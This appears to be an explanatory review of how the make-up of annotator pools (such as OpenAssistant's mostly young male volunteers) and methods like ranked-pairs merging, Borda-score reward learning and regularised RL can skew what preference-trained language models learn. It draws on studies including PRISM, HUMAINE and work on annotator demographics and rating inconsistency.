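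### How models pick up a prolific writer's habits

A model can learn to recognise prolific contributors, whether or not their preferences are unusual. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three language-understanding datasets. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

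Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that was then close to the best on all three datasets, with and without a label identifying each example's writer. In a separate test, they removed all the examples by five less prolific writers from the training data, then compared the model's accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on a random selection of the same size. They repeated this test with five different groups of writers for each dataset.

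| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share from the five most prolific writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Effective number of writers, at most | 12 | 10 | 67 |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on unseen writers, in percentage points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

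The effective numbers of writers are calculated from the shares that Geva and colleagues report for the top five writers in each dataset. They are upper limits because they assume that the remaining writers each contributed the same amount. CommonsenseQA had 132 writers, but influence over the dataset was spread no more widely than it would be among 10 equally active writers.

Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy on all three datasets. The evidence is weakest for CommonsenseQA, where a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the writer's identity were useless. The model could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means it found all of a writer's examples and made no false attributions. The scores for MNLI's top writers were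 below 0.5.

OpenBookQA was the only dataset with large and consistent losses on unseen writers, with accuracy falling for all five groups. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others. Each CommonsenseQA group had at most about 100 questions, and the results varied a lot between repeated runs, so the result for any one group is weak evidence.

Geva and colleagues tested the objection that some writers simply produce harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were merely hard, adding a few of them to the training data should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top writers. In MNLI it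 hardly changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even distribution of work may have made the model less dependent on individual writers.

The writers in these tasks supplied questions that had correct answers, rather than choosing which of two answers they preferred. The study is good evidence that a model can learn individual writers' habits when a few people write most of the data. The same could plausibly happen with OpenAssistant's replies, which volunteers also wrote freely, but the study does not show that prolific volunteers ranked replies differently from others.

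Geva and colleagues recommend that test data come from people who supplied none of the training data, which is relevant to how developers test reward models. Kilcher and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out pairs of replies, but do not say that different people had written or ranked them. If the same power users contributed to both the training and test data, a high score could partly reflect that the reward model had learned what those users liked.

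### Whether heavy contributors prefer different answers

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between activity and preference in a preference dataset. After warning about engaged users, Kilcher and colleagues called for research on the effect of uneven contribution when contributors have a clear, general task. It is reasonable to suspect that contribution frequency biases OpenAssistant's data, but without such a measurement, the size and direction of any bias are unknown.

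Heavy contributors differ from others in some related kinds of work. Demartini and colleagues describe the Wikidata study as finding that the few prolific editors contributed in a substantially different way from the many occasional ones. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed paid US workers who described images and answered questions about them, and found that a small, persistent minority completed an extremely large number of tasks. The long-term workers were older and more often female than the workers as a whole. Heavy contributors to other projects may therefore not be young men, even if OpenAssistant's were. But a difference in age or gender matters here only if it goes with a difference in preferences.

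Doing a lot of annotation may also change how someone judges. Bai and colleagues discouraged workers from repeating themselves, and thought that people who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained stressful or distressing conditions could shift raters' preferences over time. If practice or strain changes people's judgements, giving each person equal weight would reduce the heavy contributors' influence but would not recover their original preferences.

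*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct check, but it examines how inconsistently annotators rate, not how much they contribute. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful different requests are, removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The covariance identity, with a weight of one for each annotator kept and zero for each one removed, implies that inconsistency was correlated with the ratings people gave. The choice of which annotators to count can therefore matter a great deal, but this result does not show that the amount of work people do has a similar effect.

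Anyone with a preference dataset that includes annotator identifiers could make the missing comparison. They would choose a feature of the answers, such as warmth, and calculate the share of all comparisons in which the warmer answer won. They would then calculate that share for each annotator and average the results. The first figure minus the second equals Cov(n, v) / mean(n), where n is the number of comparisons an annotator made and v is the share in which that annotator chose the warmer answer, so the calculation needs no demographic information.

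The difference would be harder to interpret. If heavy contributors choose different tasks, they may favour warm answers more often because they see more prompts that call for warmth. To rule this out, a project would have to give everyone some of the same pairs or assign pairs at random. Heavy contributors may also be better at spotting factual mistakes, and most people would want to keep differences that arise from that skill. Finding no gap for warmth would not rule out gaps for length, humour or politics, so a careful study would need to test several features.

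## Whether different people prefer different answers

The OpenAssistant volunteers who answered the survey were mostly young men. This would do little harm to the dataset if young men liked the same answers as everyone else. With two groups of people, and every annotator counting equally, the error that a skewed pool introduces is

error in A's support = (group's share of the pool − its share of the target population) × (group's preference for A − everyone else's preference for A)

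Suppose men make up 89% of a pool and 50% of its target population. If men prefer answer A 10 percentage points more often than everyone else, the pool overstates A's support by (0.89 − 0.50) × 10, or 3.9 points. If the preference gap is only 2 points, the pool overstates A's support by about 0.8 points, which few people would worry about.

When large and varied samples of people rate AI models, different demographic groups rank the models differently. But knowing a person's demographics hardly helps researchers predict their individual judgements.

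### PRISM

Most preference datasets can't show whether different people prefer different answers because they don't record who made each judgement. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023.

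Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for paid online studies. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they recruited samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. Prolific's workers in other countries are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of participants. Everyone spoke English, and the overall sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

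Each participant went through the same stages.

1. A survey. Participants described their demographics, their values and their experience of language models, and scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality.
2. Six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in the participant's community, culture or country.
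3. Ratings. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.
4. Continuation. The highest-rated model carried on the conversation, offering two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. At the end, participants explained what they had liked and disliked.

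Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, so that length would not sway people. This probably also hid any disagreement between groups about how long or thorough an answer should be.

The first of three case studies examined whether different people raise different topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics by meaning. For each topic, the study then estimated how the probability of someone raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation constant. Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often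 than Americans did.

Identity affects what people ask about, but not so much that different groups discuss entirely separate topics. When Kirk and colleagues looked at small neighbourhoods of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would have been. One neighbourhood, in which everyone asked whether God exists, contained seven religious people and seven irreligious ones. People still rated answers differently when the prompts were the same, so differences in topic cannot explain all of the disagreement.

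### How groups ranked the models

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues compared which models people preferred, using 6,669 conversations by 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. They treated each pair of answers to the same opening prompt as a contest, then scored the models using a random walk between them that tends to move towards the winner of each contest. A model ranks higher the more time the walk would spend at it.

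The ranking of models depended on where people were from. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama 2 model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

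These models are nearly three years old, so their rankings are now only of historical interest. The finding that the order depends on who is asked could still apply, but some of that variation is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, sampling noise spread the collective preference fairly evenly among the top ten models. The ranking by region covers seven regions, so each had on average fewer than 180 of the 1,246 participants. In a sample of that size, a model could climb several places even if the region's tastes were not unusual.

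Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where self-selected visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the Arena, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. This may not be because different people voted, since Arena visitors also ask many more questions about programming, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversy. Kirk and colleagues list the mix of people, the mix of prompts and the incentives as possible explanations, but their data cannot separate these.

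Some of the differences between models had simpler causes. Participants gave significantly lower scores to refusals, and somewhat lower ones to answers with phrases about being an AI without opinions. Longer answers scored higher, even within the 50-word limit. But together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### Letting one group choose for everyone

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for a whole country. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative American sample, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each group picked the model to which it gave the highest average rating. They then calculated how satisfied the whole sample, and people outside the favoured groups, would be with that model. They repeated the experiment on the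 British sample.

They compared two ways of drawing the group by checking whether one was at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of satisfaction, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. This ranks the methods but does not measure the gap between them, which may be small.

Larger representative groups chose better than smaller ones. In the American sample, 100 men chose worse for the population than a representative sample of 100 people did. When only one group chose, everyone outside it tended to be less satisfied.

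The result for White participants was odder. Groups of 100 White people chose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, yet non-White people were worse off. Kirk and colleagues point out that an average can conceal the welfare of a minority. An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that 60% of a population is White, and that two models receive these average ratings:

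| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72 | 64 | 68.8 |
| Model Y | 69 | 68 | 68.6 |

A White group sees a clear lead for X and nearly always picks it, while a representative group sees almost a tie and often picks Y. Because X has a tiny overall lead, the White group does slightly better by the population's average, but its choice leaves everyone else four points worse off. Whether the representative group did worse depends on whether a developer cares only about the average.

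People didn't prefer any single model's answers most of the time. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, well above the 25% expected if all four answers on the screen were equally good. The variation isn't purely disagreement between people, since the same person may like one model's answer about recipes and another's about religion.

### HUMAINE and the importance of age

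A much larger study found clearer differences between groups, and the largest were between age groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, for which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants. They argue that developers should test models on demographically balanced samples, which Prolific sells access to. They have released the data, so others can check the result.

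Petrova and colleagues recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models, shown side by side. After at least three turns, participants picked the better model, or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and gives each competing model a general score plus an adjustment for each of the rater's groups. They weighted the results to match census data.

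Disagreement, measured as the average distance between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank, was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people, and it ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the top model.

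A shift of 2.8 places may overstate the difference in opinion, because models that are nearly tied can move several places when opinion barely changes. Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable. The leading models' scores were further apart, so their changes in rank are better evidence of a real difference between age groups.

The harder problem is that participants chose what to talk about. Each person's comparison was fair, because both models received the same messages, but people of different ages may have sent different kinds of message. Suppose that everyone, whatever their age, prefers model A on 70% of programming questions and 40% of health questions. If 60% of younger people's questions are about programming, they prefer A

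0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

of the time. If only 20% of older people's questions are, they prefer it

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

of the time. The two age groups now have different favourites, although a younger and an older person who asked the same question would agree. PRISM's participants did ask about somewhat different things at different ages, so some of HUMAINE's age gap could easily come from this. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control how complex the tasks were, either.

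Older people also chose ties more often. The share of overall ties rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have different expectations of what AI should accomplish. The same pattern would appear if older people's questions were simpler and both models handled them well.

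Petrova and colleagues did not stratify by gender, so HUMAINE provides no evidence about it. But if HUMAINE's age result holds up, the median age of 26 in OpenAssistant's survey may be more of a concern than the 89.1% male share, which attracts more attention.

The effects of belonging to different groups may not add up, although the main analysis assumes they do. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption using the rate of ties. Among Americans, combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the variation between subgroups beyond what each factor explained separately. Among Britons, combinations of politics and ethnicity explained about 50%, but chance could have inflated that figure because some subgroups were very small. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, contributed only 26 observations.

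### How groups can differ when membership predicts little

Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. The majorities disagree, so a table of each group's favourite answer would show a complete reversal. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would easily detect the 10-point difference, which is more than four times its standard error of about 2.2 points.

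Age is nearly useless here for guessing what one person prefers. Someone who always guesses "warm" for older people and "blunt" for younger people will be right 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Each group's average lies 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 1% of the total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other 99% is disagreement among people in the same age group.

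The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's behaviour from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an earlier finding by Sap and colleagues that White annotators were on average more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic. This does not mean that any particular White annotator would do so.

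Conversely, a failure to predict individuals' preferences from their demographics does not show that groups agree on average. In the example, age explains just 1% of the variance, but a developer who collected answers only from older people would still train a model on the wrong majority preference.

### Predicting individual judgements from demographics

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict who will find a comment toxic. They compared three versions of a model using 111,780 labels that 5,002 American annotators gave to 22,360 social media comments.

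1. The basic version had a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. All the annotators shared the rest of the model.
2. The demographic version added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which all of that group's members shared.
3. The control version had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to them at random, keeping the sizes of the groups unchanged.

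The control was needed because extra layers might improve a model regardless of what they represent. Neither addition helped significantly. The three versions had F1 scores of 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100 for women's labels, and 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63 for men's. Results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation, and the random groups often scored slightly higher than the real ones.

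This is weaker evidence against group differences than it may appear, because the basic version was already trained on each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person on average. If a woman judges comments differently from most men, her labels already contain that information, so adding her gender as an input helps little. Orlikowski and colleagues make this point, and accept that group membership can help when nothing else is known about a person.

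In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 judgements by 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment, or conversations with AI for safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

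When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions somewhat. Adding each annotator's ID number improved them much more, and combining it with demographics made no further difference. When the annotators were new, the ID number was useless, and demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographics had helped with familiar annotators mainly when a person's combination of attributes was unique in the data. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it, but it had apparently learned little about Hispanic women in general.

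The test on new annotators fills the main gap in the 2023 study. It suggests that for ordinary judgements of tone and offensiveness, average differences between these groups either are small or vary so much from text to text that a model cannot learn them from a few hundred people. But neither study asked annotators to choose between two answers or included political views, which HUMAINE found slightly more important than ethnicity. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, a smaller study by Jiang and colleagues found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

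### Studies that found little difference on average

Two studies tested more directly whether groups differ by comparing their averages, and found very little difference. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's judgements of emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment in tweets and blog posts, and whether one statement follows from another. They measured the difference between the sexes, then shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes up to 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a larger difference.

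Men and women differed significantly only on sentiment, where men more often chose intermediate labels such as "somewhat positive". Neither men nor women agreed more with their own gender than with the other. The lack of a significant difference on word similarity is especially informative, because the dataset's makers had included some word pairs that men or women were particularly likely to associate, which should have made a difference easier to find.

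The headline ratings are much weaker evidence because they came from only three men and three women. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways, so even the most extreme result possible would arise by chance one time in ten. Biester and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other tasks or demographic groups.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to those people ask an assistant. They had a language model turn items from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice, such as whether to book a discounted trip to Iceland before checking one's savings when the offer expires in five minutes. Each of the 2,262 scenarios had two possible actions, one showing a trait such as impulsiveness and the other its opposite. For each scenario, ten raters from a pool of 550,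 mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, judged which action was preferable.

The table gives the average support for the action that showed the trait.

| Trait | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 46% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
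| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe these rates as consistent across groups. Men and women never differ by more than two points, so the average from an 89% male pool would have been less than one point off the population's. Excluding groups with only a few dozen ratings, the largest gap in the full results is six points, in empathy between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45 to 54. Age again seems to matter slightly more than gender.

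Taubenfeld and colleagues found that no group was more empathetic or impulsive overall, but they report only averages for each trait, which can hide differences between groups on particular dilemmas. For example, if women chose the empathetic action in 60% of family scenarios and 20% of workplace scenarios, and men did the reverse, both would average 40%. Individuals certainly differed on particular dilemmas, since many scenarios divided the ten raters almost evenly.

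### When a rating does not record a preference

All of these comparisons assume that a person's ratings reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, drawing on survey research going back to the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers.

Researchers looked in PRISM for people who had rated very similar prompts and answers more than once. The person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of all such pairs of ratings, but in 56% of the median annotator's pairs. The overall share can be this much lower if a few people contributed many of the consistent pairs.

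In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by what had probably gone wrong.

- Non-attitudes (25 cases). The person had no opinion but had to enter a score. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases). The person formed a view on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One participant gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
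- Measurement artifacts (4 cases). The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task. One participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). The person seemed to have a real opinion that had not yet become firm.

These cases were listed because their scores differed, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. People who score inconsistently may also still choose consistently. PRISM's participants rated up to four answers together, and someone might reasonably give the same greeting a higher score when the alternatives are worse. That person would still pick the same winner from the same set of answers, and most reward models learn from these choices.

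Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability among the 100 annotators of PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. When annotators rated two wordings of the same request, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request reworded.

The more consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, which is why filtering changed as many as 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Random inconsistency would mostly have averaged out. Ghafouri and colleagues say in their summary that filtering causes a shift of 13.2 points, but in their results this figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

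It is also unclear whether the people removed for inconsistent scores lacked real opinions. Someone who thinks nearly every request is extremely harmful will score close to 100 every time and look consistent, because their scores can't go much higher. Someone with moderate views uses the middle of the scale, where scores can move in both directions. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove moderates along with careless annotators and introduce a new composition bias. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

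They found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, so it would be hard to avoid the problem by choosing different annotators. They also rejected carelessness as the whole explanation, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

Unstable ratings would partly explain why demographics predict individual judgements so badly, because random scores cannot be predicted. But annotators must also have some stable tendencies, because in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, the model predicted ratings considerably better when its input identified the annotator. Some of those tendencies may be habits of using the scale, such as avoiding its ends, rather than values.

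Groups may also understand the task differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, because each person may apply their own reading consistently. If older and younger people read the word differently, they would appear to have different preferences when the difference actually came from unclear instructions.

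### Which prompts divide groups

Annotator groups differ most clearly when the text is about one of them. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators did. The dataset Orlikowski and colleagues used covered toxicity in general, and they expect group membership to help more in predicting ratings of texts that refer to those groups. A pool with few LGBTQ annotators could therefore represent opinion on most comments quite well but misjudge the comments that matter most to LGBTQ people.

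Political and cultural controversies probably divide groups too, but the evidence is less direct. PRISM's rankings varied by region and by type of conversation, but the regional rankings combine all three types, so they do not show that regions disagree more about abortion than about recipes. PRISM also asked participants to rate the importance of different qualities in a model, and individuals disagreed most about whether it should reflect their own values. They rated that quality 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, while being factual, fluent or helpful averaged 86 to 89, with a standard deviation of about 15. Participants gave these ratings in the abstract, and Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between them and the reasons participants later gave for their choices.

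Groups show little sign of differing on questions where an answer is close to being right or wrong. Men and women, for example, judged the similarity of words and the logical relations between statements in much the same way. Greetings and other routine exchanges are also unlikely to produce lasting group differences, since many people have no preference about them. Individuals disagree a great deal about advice on everyday dilemmas, but on average men and women hardly differ, and neither do Americans and the English.

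HUMAINE is the main exception to this pattern. An AI model classified 71.5% of HUMAINE's conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. None of these is an obvious source of conflict between generations, yet the age groups ranked the models differently. Either people of different ages want different things even from an ordinary factual answer, perhaps in its tone or level of detail, or they asked different questions. To find out which, researchers would have to show people of all ages the same answers to the same prompts.

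## How a skewed pool reaches the trained model

When groups of annotators prefer different answers, a skewed pool produces skewed rankings. OpenAssistant's developers merged each set of rankings into a single ranking, trained a reward model on the merged rankings, and then trained an assistant using the reward model's scores. Each step can increase the influence of a group that slightly outnumbers the others in the pool.

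### Merging three rankings into one

Kilcher and colleagues merged the volunteers' rankings of replies by Tideman's method (ranked pairs) because of the "high variance in human preferences". Suppose three volunteers rank a blunt reply, a warm reply and a rambling one. All three put the rambling reply last, but two prefer the blunt reply to the warm one and the third prefers the warm reply. The merged ranking is then blunt, warm, rambling.

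1. Count the votes for each pair. The blunt and warm replies each beat the rambling one 3–0, and the blunt reply beats the warm one 2–1.
2. Accept these results in order of strength. The two 3–0 results come first, then the 2–1 result, which doesn't contradict them.
3. Read off the order. No accepted result places anything above the blunt reply, so it comes first. With the blunt reply removed, nothing beats the warm one, so it comes second.

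In the raw rankings, one of the three volunteers prefers the warm reply to the blunt one, so a reward model trained on them could learn that opinion is divided. The merged ranking compares the two replies only once, with the blunt one ahead, and would be the same if all three volunteers had agreed completely.

The method skips a result when the majorities form a cycle. If the volunteers choose the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. The method must skip one of these results, but all three are equally strong, and Kilcher and colleagues describe no rule for breaking the tie. This probably affected few labels. Three people ranking three replies at random would produce a cycle about one time in 18, and a set of two replies can't produce one.

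### Panels with a male majority

If three rankers come independently from a pool that is 89.1% male, the chance that all three are men is 0.891³, or 70.7%. The chance of exactly two men is 3 × 0.891² × 0.109, or 26.0%. Men would therefore form the majority on about 97% of panels. However, the 89.1% comes from the survey of 270 people, and the actual probabilities depend on men's share of the rankings, which is unknown.

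Two men on a three-person panel decide the label by themselves only when they agree. If men prefer the blunt reply 60% of the time, two men will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, the third member casts the deciding vote, whatever their gender.

The pool's gender make-up changes the labels only where men's preferences differ from those of other annotators. The table shows how often the blunt reply would win a single vote and a three-person majority vote if men preferred it 60% of the time.

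| Others' preference for the blunt reply | Single votes, 89.1% male pool | Merged labels, 89.1% male pool | Single votes, half-male pool | Merged labels, half-male pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 58% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 60.0% | 64.8% |

Merging increases the error from 7.8 points to 11.6 in the first row and from 0.8 points to 1.1 in the second. The third row has no error.

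Collecting more rankings for each set would make the merged label match the majority's preference more reliably, but it would also hide more of the minority's preference. With 101 rankers per set, the blunt reply in the first row would win about 94% of the labels in the mostly male pool, although its support in that pool would still be 57.8%.

### One score for people who want different things

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the person who judged the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator was following, which varies when a developer pools comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for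 harmlessness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues, like Halpern and colleagues, prove that standard preference learning on such pooled data ranks answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

One paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

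A made-up version with three students shows how this happens. The first three rows of numbers list how much each answer is worth to each student.

| | Essay tips | Interview advice | Grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First high-income student | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second high-income student | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Low-income student | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Average value | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Borda score | 67% | 50% | 33% |
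| Best-fitting reward | 0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |

In each pairing with another answer, two of the three students prefer essay tips, so essay tips score 67%. Only one of the three prefers grant information in each of its pairings, so it scores 33%, although it has by far the highest average value. A comparison records which answer a student prefers but not by how much, so the fitted rewards would be the same even if the low-income student valued the grant information at 1,000.

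Recruiting more low-income students puts grant information first only if their share of the pool becomes large. If that share is q and everyone else is split evenly between the two high-income types, the Borda score of grant information is q and that of essay tips is (3 − q)/4, so grant information ranks first only when q is above 60%. However, it has the highest average value once q is above about 16%. If 30% of the assistant's users had low incomes, a reward model trained on a perfectly representative pool would therefore still rank essay tips first, even though grant information had the highest average value.

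Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value instead. That only helps if people's ratings are reliable and one person's 10 means the same as another's, and both are doubtful. The problem is easier to avoid when the prompt reveals the hidden context. If a student mentions money troubles, for example, the reward model can learn to score grant information highly for that prompt.

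Drawing on voting theory, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scoring also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the second high-income student falsely ranks essay tips last, all three answers tie at 50%, so that student's favourite, interview advice, is no longer behind. Kilcher and colleagues report no such tactical ranking, but an open project can't easily exclude people who want to influence the result.

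OpenAssistant's merging would have hurt the low-income student further. With these three students as the panel, ranked pairs would put essay tips first, interview advice second and grant information last. Grant information beats neither alternative in this merged ranking, so its Borda score falls from 33% to zero.

### From a small lead to a habit

Training the assistant against the reward model can turn a narrow lead into an almost invariable choice. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the assistant's earlier behaviour, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is

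odds after training = odds before training × exp(lead / β)

In the first row of the earlier table, the blunt reply won 61.6% of the merged labels in the mostly male pool, which gives it a score lead of 0.47. If the assistant was equally likely to be blunt or warm before training, then with β = 1 it would be blunt 61.6% of the time afterward, matching the labels. With β = 0.1, the odds of a blunt reply would rise by a factor of about 114, and the assistant would be blunt 99% of the time. These figures show the direction of the effect but not its usual size, because real training stops short of this optimum and tone is only one of many things affecting an answer's score.

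Most of this exaggeration comes from training rather than from the skew. If a population really preferred bluntness 57.8% of the time, an assistant trained with β = 0.1 on a perfect sample of single votes would be blunt about 96% of the time. But here a half-male pool would have given bluntness no lead, and the assistant would have kept its original mixture of styles.

The rankings also influenced models that OpenAssistant's developers trained without a reward model. For example, they trained an assistant based on the language model Falcon to imitate only the top-ranked conversation threads. If the rankers preferred blunt replies, most of the examples it learned from would have been blunt.

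Reinforcement learning had mixed results for OpenAssistant. Among the assistants based on LLaMA 30B, the one trained against a reward model scored higher than an imitation-trained one in a contest judged by language models (1068 points against 979), about the same on OpenAI's set of evaluations, and lower on a programming test. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the results were mixed partly because their reward model learned from replies that people had written, whereas InstructGPT's learned from the model's own outputs. If the reward model had only a weak influence on the assistant, so did any skew in the reward model's training data. However, these tests measured ability, and the assistant's tone or values might have changed more.

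### Models trained on one group's ratings

PRISM simulated different groups choosing among finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on different groups' ratings.

In one study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, each read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to play a role, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

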